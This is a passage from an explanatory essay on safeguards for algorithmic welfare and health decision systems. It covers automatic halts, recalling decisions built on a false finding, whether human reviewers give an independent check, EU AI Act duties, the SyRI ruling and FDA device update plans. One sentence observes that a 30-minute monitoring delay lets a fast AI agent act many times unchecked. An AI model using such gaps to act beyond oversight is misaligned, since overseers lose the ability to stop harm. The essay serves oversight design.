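An automatic halt limits the damage while people find out what went wrong. Pan and colleagues recommend such "circuit breakers" for networks of agents but present no test of them. The Flash Crash provides evidence that a halt can work, and that badly coordinated halts can make things worse.

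Designers need to choose what happens during the halt. A welfare agency could keep paying everyone while it stops new suspensions, though it would then pay some fraudsters for longer. Switching off a hospital's warning system might leave patients in danger, so the hospital would need extra staff or an older warning system to take over. Someone also needs the authority to act in time. Carlucci and colleagues examined controls that included a 30-minute monitoring delay, during which a fast AI agent could take many actions.

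Halts work better against sudden failures than slow ones. A limit of 50 suspensions a day would stop a faulty update from suspending 2,000 people overnight, but a feedback loop that added a few wrong suspensions each week would not trigger it.

After a halt, or a successful appeal, the agency still has to undo the decisions that relied on the mistake. If the two agencies corrected only the original 990 wrong flags, about 1,370 would remain at the first and 6,080 at the second. A full recall would work through the consequences in order:

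1. Withdraw the false finding about Anna.
2. Find every decision that used it, including those at other offices.
3. Recalculate each one without the finding. Ben's score falls from 75 to 60, so his payments resume.
4. Repeat the search for any decision that relied on Ben's flag.
5. Remove the false labels from the training data and retrain the model.

The agency can do this only if it recorded which information each decision used. Recall will still miss some effects, such as a caseworker's lingering suspicion of Anna. The case for recall is based mainly on arithmetic and on failures like the Dutch fraud list, whose entries reached other public bodies. A trial could compare how many wrong decisions remain uncorrected with and without recall.

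### When a human reviewer is an independent check

A good reviewer can prevent far more wrong flags than they reject, because each wrong flag can cause others. If reviewers at the second agency catch 80% of wrong flags before those flags can spread or enter the training data, the number of people wrongly flagged falls from 7,070 to about 250. If they catch only 10%, it falls to about 4,360.

More than forty US government policies require some human involvement in algorithmic decisions, according to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023). The paper warns of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses without considering how the two will work together. The resulting system may combine a person's slowness with a machine's inflexibility.

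Reviewers can have very different jobs. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, including correcting errors, slowing a process down, protecting people's dignity and taking responsibility. A reviewer may be good at giving claimants a sympathetic hearing but still catch few mistakes.

Reviewers also need the freedom to disagree. Many American states require doctors to consult software that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. Crootof and colleagues point out that doctors who overrule the score risk prosecution for overprescribing, even though the company behind the software says the score does not replace a doctor's judgement. Because of that risk, a doctor's agreement is poor evidence that the score is right.

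Two fatal car crashes show how oversight can fail even when it is in place. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2020) draws on official investigations of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 and a Tesla whose driver died in 2016. Uber's managers could review their test drivers' behavior but rarely did. The Tesla driver could have taken over from Autopilot but had come to rely on it too much to react in time.

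Research on people who use AI advice gives further reason for caution. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) summarises studies in which users often accepted wrong recommendations and explanations did not reliably help. It also suggests that repeated good results can lead people to trust a system more than it deserves. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks have begun to worry about this. However, Kasneci and Kasneci's paper is a perspective with no new data, and professionals don't always defer to AI. Clinicians at the Toronto hospital disagreed with 34 of 100 alerts, although this figure doesn't show how often they were right.

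Teaching reviewers to distrust the machine can backfire. The captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain often ran the ship's unreliable new navigation system in manual mode. According to Crootof and colleagues, this switched off safeguards without the captain's knowledge and contributed to a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors.

A reviewer is an independent check only to the extent that their judgement rests on evidence other than the model's score. At the welfare agency, this means reading the claimant's file and recording a view before seeing the score. The reviewer also needs enough time and the power to stop a suspension.

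The agency can test this by giving reviewers the same set of settled claims, with the score visible on a randomly chosen half. Suppose they uphold 20% of wrong flags when they can't see the score and 70% when they can. Seeing the score then raises the rate by 50 percentage points, and the reviewers' approval adds little to the model's score. Even reviewers who pass this test will miss an error in the file, such as Anna's false finding, unless they can check the original evidence.

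### What the law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. The same paragraph requires all high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems.

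The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. Duties for the listed uses now start in December 2027, and duties for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, start in August 2028.

Article 15(4)'s rule for systems that continue to learn clearly covers a model that updates itself, but it is less clear whether it covers one that staff retrain once a year, even though the feedback can be just as strong. The article also sets no maximum loop gain and doesn't mention linked records, so the general duty of resilience would have to cover the spread of errors from Anna to Ben. It mainly binds the developer, but in the fraud example the developer sold both agencies the same model, and the difference between 2,360 and 7,070 wrong flags came from how each agency used it.

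The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the Act as an example of how not to regulate human oversight. The final version requires more than a person's presence, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the reviewers catch.

Older laws can also apply to a whole decision system. In 2020, a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud, and the legislation behind it violated the European Convention on Human Rights. As Dobbe recounts, the court objected that the legislation did not reveal which objective facts could justify concluding that someone posed a higher risk, and a more accurate model would not have resolved this objection.

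In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a plan for future updates to a medical device when it approves the device itself. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what effects they could have. It can then make those changes without a new application each time. If the plan involves retraining on hospital records, the tests need to allow for contamination bias.

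The FDA also requires some medical devices to be tested for whether their intended users can operate them effectively. Crootof and colleagues recommend such rules, and those for trains and nuclear reactors, as a model for regulating AI. After the Three Mile Island accident, for example, American regulators began requiring certain applicants for reactor permits to design control rooms around research on how people work with machines.
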